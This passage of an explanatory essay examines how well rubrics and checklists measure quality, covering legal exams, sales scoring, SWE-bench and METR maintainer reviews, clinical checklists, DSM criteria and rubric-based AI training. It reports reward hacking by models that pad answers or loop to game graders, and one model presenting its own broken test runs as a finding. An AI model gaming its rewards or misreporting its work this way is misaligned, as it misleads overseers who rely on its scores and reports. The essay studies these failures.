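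The result may also depend on the rubrics used. Legal experts wrote them and other experts reviewed them, but a review does not establish that better work earns a higher total. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items concerned one of the six qualities in Claude's instructions, and most of those concerned completeness. Rubrics with more items on judgment or nuance might have done better.

The lawyers who used the *JudgmentBench* rubrics did not agree closely with one another. Where more than one lawyer scored the same answer, their agreement was 0.442, which limits a single score's correlation with any outcome to about 0.66. Chen and colleagues cite *JudgmentBench* in their survey while warning that a rubric can produce strong agreement and still miss the outcomes that matter. The warning is sound, but *JudgmentBench* is not an example of it, because its rubrics had low agreement as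 well as low validity.

### Why some researchers still prefer rubrics

Nagl accepts that comparing pairs of answers recovered their order better than rubrics did, but still recommends rubrics as the default for legal exams. A student who fails needs to know which standard the examiner applied and where the answer fell short. A rubric provides that explanation, which a ranking does not, and lets the student challenge a particular verdict. Nagl also recommends that an examiner read every answer and make the final decision.

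Comparisons also don't give an overseer a minimum standard. If two replies to the man with chest pain both omit emergency advice, an expert can say which is better, but neither should reach him. A developer could use comparisons to check whether a rubric ranks answers sensibly, then use the rubric to explain the scores and set the minimum.

The choice of items can greatly affect validity. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which AI graders used rubrics to pick the better answer in each of 1,147 difficult pairs. Replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised the graders' accuracy by 27% on average. The models' rubrics tended to emphasize format and length and to miss unstated requirements, such as a plan's feasibility or safety. In another test, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric but only 42.9% with a crude model-generated one. Graders could apply such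 items consistently and still choose worse answers than they would with no rubric.

### Rubric scores and sales

A purchase is easier to verify than the quality of a legal memo. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, studied a Chinese matchmaking service whose consultants sell subscriptions to parents of unmarried adults. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human consultants on seven qualities, each from one to five. Twenty-five of the conversations had led to a purchase.

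| Score | Correlation with a purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.368 |
| Judging when to move forward and when to pause | 0.354 |
| Remembering what the parent said earlier | 0.018 |
| All seven qualities, equally weighted | 0.272 |
| All seven, with new weights based on these results | 0.351 |

The equally weighted total predicted purchases less well than its best parts because it included qualities that had little to do with buying. If we average a score that correlates with purchases at 0.37 with an equally variable score that is uncorrelated with both the first score and purchases, the average correlates with purchases at 0.37 / √2, or about 0.26.

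The new weights raised the correlation to 0.351, but Chen, Liu and colleagues chose and tested them on the same 60 conversations, which tends to exaggerate the gain. With so few conversations, the true value behind the 0.272 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.49. The near-zero result for memory is also hard to interpret, because memory may not matter to buyers, or the consultants may have differed too little in memory for an effect to show.

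The direction of causation is also uncertain. A consultant who asks good questions may sell more, but a parent who already wants to buy may also answer more questions and make the consultant seem better at asking them.

Comparing rubric scores with an outside measure can easily mislead, as happened in an earlier pilot. The pilot combined human conversations, chosen from completed sales, with AI conversations that led to no sales. Across these 14 conversations, higher scores went with fewer sales, which suggested that the rubric favored worse conversations. This pattern largely disappeared once the researchers studied human consultants alone.

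Even a rubric that predicted sales perfectly might not measure what every overseer wants. The company may want more subscriptions, while a consumer regulator may want to know whether the parents understood the price. A consultant who pressures hesitant parents could score well on the company's measure and badly on the regulator's.

### Code that passes its tests

Software tests are almost perfectly reliable, because they normally give the same result each time they run on the same code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, uses such tests to decide whether an AI agent has fixed a problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared those test results with the judgment of people who would have to maintain the code.

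In METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff reviewed one agent's work on 18 tasks for problems such as missing documentation. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a stronger test, in which four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a software project accepts) reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

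The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. The automatic scores were still, on average, 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' adjusted scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

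Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. The tests checked only some of the properties the maintainers wanted, so the others had no effect on the score.

The 68% also shows how unreliable a single expert decision can be. The adjustment assumes that maintainers would reject equally good AI and human changes at the same rate. In ordinary work, a developer could revise a rejected change, but the agents had only one attempt. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may write cleaner code. METR does not conclude that the benchmark is useless for comparing models, since a test can overstate every model's success and still rank them correctly.

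Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a problem whose tests require a function with a specific name, which a solution doesn't need, so many correct solutions fail. METR found this kind of error on only one of 27 problems it checked, but it is easy to miss because the tests reject the same correct solution every time.

Under German law, an examiner may not mark a defensible, well-argued exam solution as wrong because it differs from the expected one. According to Nagl, researchers have yet to test whether AI graders of legal answers follow this rule.

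### Scores on real office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the items that Epoch would use to evaluate an employee, but that the work on every task would still have needed revision or rejection.

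In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Such a report could still meet several items on planning or presentation, but its conclusion would mislead a researcher who relied on it.

These scores matched the models' standing on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The next pair of models roughly tied on the index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2. Neither model met the employee standard on any task.

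The 17-point gap is evidence that two models with similar benchmark results can differ in practical work. It is weaker evidence about rubrics, because Epoch's hand grades probably also came from a list of items, as they did in October. A better test would be to ask the staff who need the work whether they would accept it, without showing them the item scores.

Hong and colleagues also describe a favorable case, in which Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. An overseer can more easily trust a high score when staff have used the work and found it good enough.

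### Checklists and clinical skill

Medical schools have compared checklists with overall ratings for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, each student performs the same tasks, often with an actor as the patient, while an examiner marks a list of expected actions. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a study from Saudi Arabia, notes that these checklists often don't show whether a student did poorly for lack of knowledge, skill or reasoning. Overall ratings can take these into account but are more open to bias.

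In 1999, Brian Hodges and colleagues published the best-known result against checklists. Fourteen medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each interviewed two actors playing patients. An examiner completed a yes-or-no checklist and gave an overall rating. The experienced doctors received significantly better overall ratings than the other groups but significantly worse checklist scores.

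Experienced doctors may ask fewer questions because they know which answers will help. A checklist that gives a point for each expected question would then favor a student who asks them all. However, the experienced doctors were not significantly better at diagnosing the patients, so the study does not establish that their interviews were better. The examiners could also see whom they were rating, so a doctor's age or confidence may have raised the overall rating.

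*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared overall ratings and checklist scores with the results of a knowledge test taken by 142 trainees. Test results had a statistically significant correlation of 0.27 with overall ratings and a non-significant correlation of 0.14 with checklist scores. The difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The checklist was also unreliable, so its low correlation may come partly from inconsistent marking rather than a poor choice of items.

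Checklists did better in a study of heart ultrasound. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, both the checklist and the overall rating distinguished between levels of expertise among 45 physicians, and the checklist was more reliable. Its items used a five-point scale, so examiners could give more credit for a better image instead of just recording that the physician had obtained one. The task was also more uniform than a patient interview, since every physician examined a healthy person under standard conditions.

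Structured ratings have also predicted patient outcomes. John Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to submit a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from one to five on several aspects of technical skill, without knowing who was operating. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. Averaging so many ratings would have reduced random error, and the scale covered skills that plausibly affect complications. But the raters judged the degree of each skill, so the result supports structured expert judgment more directly than it supports yes-or-no items.

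HealthBench cannot provide a comparable test because it has no patients to follow. A developer could apply similar items to real consultations and compare the scores with later events, such as whether a patient with chest pain reached a hospital in time. The comparison would have to account for how ill each patient was at the start, since sicker patients may do badly even after excellent advice.

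## What happens when the checklist becomes the target

A checklist that tracks quality well when people use it only to measure may stop tracking it once someone works toward the items. The risk depends on how the items relate to what they measure. Criteria index a condition when they are fallible signs of it, as fever is of infection. They define a condition when having it just means meeting them, as being a legal adult just means having reached a certain age.

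Kenneth Kendler applies this distinction to the DSM in *DSM disorders and their criteria* (2017) and argues that its criteria index disorders rather than define them. If the criteria defined depression, they could never misclassify a patient, because having depression would mean meeting them. Yet psychiatrists revise the criteria on the assumption that earlier versions misclassified some patients.

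### What the criteria for depression leave out

In an earlier article, *The Phenomenology of Major Depression and the Representativeness and Nature of DSM Criteria*, Kendler compared the DSM's list with 19 psychiatry textbooks published between 1899 and 1956. The textbooks described 18 symptoms and signs of depression. The DSM-5 criteria for major depression cover ten of them well, and the melancholia criteria cover an eleventh. The DSM-5 criteria partly cover two more and omit the other five.

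| Symptom or sign | Textbooks that describe it | DSM-5 criteria for major depression |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 19 of 19 | Partly covered |
| Slow, quiet or sparse speech | 17 | Missing |
| Loss of will or initiative | 15 | Missing |
| Anxiety | 14 | Missing |
| Feeling that oneself or the world is unreal | 12 | Missing |
| Fatigue | 8 | Covered |

Some of these omissions are justified. Anxiety occurs in many disorders, so it does little to distinguish depression from them. A sense of unreality is subtle and slow to assess, and clinicians may not agree on whether a patient has it. An index can leave both out and still identify depression. Kendler compares such an index to the Apgar score, which rates newborns on five quick observations and predicts their survival well, although a high score isn't the same thing as health.

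The textbooks record what their authors thought was worth describing, and many of those authors treated severely ill patients in hospitals. The comparison therefore shows that the DSM's list is narrower than the older descriptions, but not that a longer list would identify depression better.

Kendler expects the DSM's defenders to reply that clinicians use the criteria to reach a diagnosis, then put them aside and evaluate the whole patient. The manual even describes associated features that are not on the list. Another reply is that a measure can serve as a provisional definition. Doctors diagnose migraine from the number, length and character of the headaches, and they have no separate test that could show the diagnosis to be wrong. Depression is closer to migraine than to a heart attack in this respect. But a provisional definition can still be poor, so even on this view clinicians have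 a reason to look beyond the list.

### Hyman and Andreasen on the costs of the DSM

Steven Hyman, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 1996 to 2001, thought the field had largely forgotten that the categories were provisional. Hyman (2010), in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, warned against reification, or treating a useful label as something that exists independently of the people applying it. Grant reviewers and journal editors almost always required DSM diagnoses, so researchers rarely tested alternatives.

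Hyman's best evidence concerns schizophrenia. Problems with memory and control of thought cause much of its lasting disability, but DSM-IV did not mention them. The US Food and Drug Administration held that it could not, on its own, accept them as a target for new drugs, and did so only after a series of meetings among officials, academics and companies. Hyman also suspects that DSM categories doomed the genetic studies of the 1990s, many of which collected only enough information to make a DSM diagnosis. That evidence is weaker because, as he acknowledges, the genetic methods of the time were also inadequate.

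Defenders of shared definitions can point out that research was worse without them. The gap between American and British diagnoses of schizophrenia mattered to patients because lithium treats bipolar disorder but not schizophrenia. Hyman agrees that psychiatry needs a common language. The manual also includes warnings about its limits, though Hyman doubts that many people read them.

Nancy Andreasen was one of the leaders of DSM-III, according to Psychiatric Times (2025). In *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America* (2006), she argued that taking a patient's history had often shrunk to going through the DSM's checklists, and that students memorized criteria for exams instead of learning about symptoms the manual left out. A clinician who asks only about the listed criteria might never learn that the world looks unreal to a patient.

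Andreasen argued from long experience and offered no survey of how clinicians' interviews had changed. As she tells it, the psychoanalysts who dominated American psychiatry before DSM-III discounted patients' accounts of their symptoms and paid little attention to describing them carefully. So checklists may have narrowed interviews at the few institutions that had kept the older tradition of careful description, while making interviews elsewhere more thorough.

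DSM-III called a diagnosis "an initial step in a comprehensive evaluation" and said that clinicians would always need more information, so it is fair to say that the list was never meant to replace the interview. Andreasen accepts this and calls the result an unintended consequence. Exams and insurers made the criteria important despite the caveats in the introduction.

### How a rubric becomes a training reward

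AI developers often use rubrics in a way that makes the items a target on purpose. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use a common version of the procedure:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A second model grades each answer against the rubric.
3. Each answer's share of the available points becomes its reward.
4. The program compares each reward with the other 15.
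5. The training procedure adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. It then repeats the process with other questions.

The comparison in the fourth step is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers about the missed warfarin tablet earned 40%, 50%, 50% and 60% of the points, their advantages would be −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training adjusts the model in the same way whether the highest-scoring answer earned its extra points with a clear warning about bleeding or with a sentence the grader wrongly counted as one. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" whatever the answer says. Because many rubrics contain that item, training rewards the habit across many questions.

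Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it was meant to represent does not. An inaccurate grader can cause this by giving points that an answer has not earned. An incomplete rubric can cause it even with a perfect grader, because it has no item that penalizes the flaw.

### Rubric scores and independent judgments

To measure the effect of an inexpensive grader, Yang's team trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers. Every 20 training steps, they tested the models on other questions and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers.

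On difficult HealthBench questions, the scores from both graders rose at first. The score Claude gave the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 percentage points between its peak and step 600. A grader that was too lenient by a constant amount would not produce opposite trends. But both graders used the same rubrics, so the experiment cannot show whether the rubrics left anything out.

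Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the items for which the model had newly gained credit.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new medical credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-OSS-120B made far fewer mistakes, but both graders made similar kinds, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or assuming that an answer had implied something it never stated.

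The researchers then asked the panel models to compare answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. Given the medical rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The judges also rated the answers on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
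| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal must come from the rubric, not the judges' ability. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding something. A longer answer can earn more points for inclusion while making more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues found that both happened during training, though they did not vary the balance of items to test whether it was the cause. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares this kind of exploitation to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data.

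The same trained model kept improving on HealthBench, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers there too. HealthBench also gives most of its weight (76%) to including things, and a second rubric is a poor check on the first if both leave out the same things.

The judges without a rubric were also AI models, and nobody tested whether patients or doctors would have agreed with them. Each training setup ran only once. The finding that answers became longer and less accurate is more informative than the exact size of the drop in "overall quality".

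### A case where human experts preferred the result

Rubric training does not always end this way. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reports a test in which machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing research plans from a model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals and judged them sounder and more likely to lead to good results. Rubric scores also rose by a relative 12% to 22% on medical and other scientific goals.

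This project differed from Mahmoud's in ways that may explain the result. In early runs the plans became much longer, so the researchers penalized any plan that exceeded a strict length limit. The limit did not apply to the model's reasoning. Before marking an item as met, the grader also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, including "no overlooked flaws", so a plan could not earn the point just by mentioning the right topic. The experts approved 84% of the rubric items.

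The experts compared only the original and final models, so the study does not show whether quality peaked earlier in training. It does show that people can prefer a model trained with a rubric even when the grader is modest, in this case a copy of the original model.

### Why items may not rank the best answers

Many items describe only the minimum. The item "Names signs of bleeding that need urgent care" distinguishes an answer with a warning from one without. An excellent answer might pick the two signs that matter most to this woman and explain them in words she will remember, but it earns the same point as an answer that lists 12 signs in small print.

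This matters little early in training, because most answers fail several items. But late in training, Yang and colleagues' largest medical model earned about 98% of the points on its training questions. If all 16 answers to a question earn every point, their advantages are zero and the model can learn nothing more from the rubric.

A single grading mistake can then have a large effect. Suppose all 16 answers deserve full marks, but the grader wrongly fails one item in one of them. By the formula above, that answer's advantage is −√15, or about −3.9, and each of the others gets about +0.26. The wrongly failed answer would get the same advantage however many points it lost, because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation.

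Answers that take shortcuts also become more common among the top scores. Suppose eight of 100 answers meet every item, four because they are excellent and four because they mention everything the grader might look for. The rubric misjudges only 4% of all the answers, but half of the eight that training will favor most. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes Chasing the Tail, an approach meant to make rubrics better at telling high-quality answers apart.

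### What the CARMO theorem proves

The proof that Chen and colleagues cite on the limits of fixed lists comes from Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*. Let c₁ to cₙ be the scores on n fixed criteria, and consider every total of the form

α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ + β

where the α's are weights and β is a constant. The theorem states that some true measure of quality, R, has zero correlation with every such total. Even with the best possible weights, the criteria predict R no better than guessing its average every time.

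The proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space of all possible scoring functions. The n criteria span at most n dimensions. If the space has more than n dimensions, some direction is at right angles to all the criteria, and R can be any function that points in that direction.

For example, a cook asks a chatbot for the oven temperature for a cake, and the right answer is either 350 °F or 180 °C. The rubric has two items, and the four possible answers are equally common.

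| Answer | "Gives the number 350" | "Uses Fahrenheit" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 °F | Met | Met | Yes |
| 350 °C | Met | Not met | No |
| 180 °F | Not met | Met | No |
| 180 °C | Not met | Not met | Yes |

With weights a and b, the correct answers score a + b and 0, and the wrong ones score a and b. Both pairs average (a + b)/2, so no choice of weights can score both correct answers above both wrong ones. A rule that passes answers meeting both items or neither would grade all four correctly. The theorem covers only weighted sums, so a veto or a conditional rule can avoid the problem. One better item, such as "The number matches the unit", can also avoid it.

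In the theorem, R is also chosen after the criteria are fixed, specifically to defeat them. The theorem does not show that anyone would want what R measures, or how often a real goal comes close to R. If R were a random pattern over 1,001 equally common answers, ten unrelated items with the best weights would explain about 1% of its variance on average. But rubric writers choose items because they expect good answers to meet them. Chen's survey presents the result as showing that fixed rubrics struggle with complex rewards, which is broader than what the theorem proves. Gupta and colleagues say that they offer insight into how fixed criteria can fail and do not refute the criteria's performance in practice.

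One proposal is to have a model write new criteria for each question, which improved results on one test of AI graders by 2.1%. The argument that these adaptive criteria avoid the theorem's problem is an informal conjecture. It assumes that the model can find the missing criterion, which is the hard part. A list written for a single question is also finite, so the theorem still applies to it.

### Remedies during training

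*Rubric Dropout* randomly drops some checklist items at each step, so that no shortcut earns points every time. All 16 answers to a question are still scored on the same items. With about half the items dropped, the average score Claude gave the largest model late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test.

With dropout, quality still declined after its peak, by 16.4 points on the science test compared with 21.5 without it. The ordinary run peaked at 67.5%, well above the later average with dropout, so a developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have done better than one who used dropout and kept training.

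Finding that moment requires a second measure, because the training score keeps rising. A stronger grader such as Claude can provide one, but Claude cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Researchers can use the signal to tell when a model has stopped learning from a rubric, but not to find what the rubric omits.

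Other researchers change the items. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins. *MetaRubric* revises items during training in response to the model's errors and aims to preserve the original requirements. Revision can catch a shortcut nobody foresaw, but it also changes the meaning of the score, since 80% on the revised items may be better or worse than 80% on the old ones. A developer who revises items therefore needs a fixed test that isn't used in training.

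Keeping a separate verdict on the whole answer is easiest when the answer can be checked. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, studied models that solve mathematics problems. After ordinary rubric training, 48.1% of one model's attempts at a competition test got stuck in loops of rechecking and rewriting, which the rubric rewarded as careful work. They then rewarded correct final answers separately and tied each rubric item to a particular step of the solution. Looping fell to 26.5%, and average accuracy across six tests was 3.57 points higher. They made several changes together, so the separate reward may account for only part of the gain.

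For medical advice, the separate verdict would have to come from a person or another model. If developers add that verdict to the reward, it becomes a target too. Yang's team notes that earlier researchers saw quality rise and then fall in the same way when they trained models on learned scores of overall preference. An overall judgment is a better safeguard when developers use it only to decide when to stop training or whether to release the model.

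### Where the comparison with psychiatry ends

The DSM's criteria influenced psychiatry through textbooks, exams, insurance and grant rules, and the changes Andreasen described took 25 years. Clinicians could still notice an unlisted symptom and ask about it. By contrast, Yang's science model lost a third of its peak score in about 400 training steps, and the rewards contained no information about anything outside the rubric.

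Psychiatric criteria and AI rubrics also differ in what they change. In Andreasen's account, the criteria changed the questions clinicians asked, while depression stayed much as it was. A patient who needs a diagnosis to get treatment may still learn which symptoms to mention. Training a model on a rubric changes the answers being graded, so a rubric that once separated good answers from bad ones may no longer do so for that model.

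Unlike psychiatrists, developers can save copies of a model throughout training, compare them without using the rubric, and go back to an earlier one.
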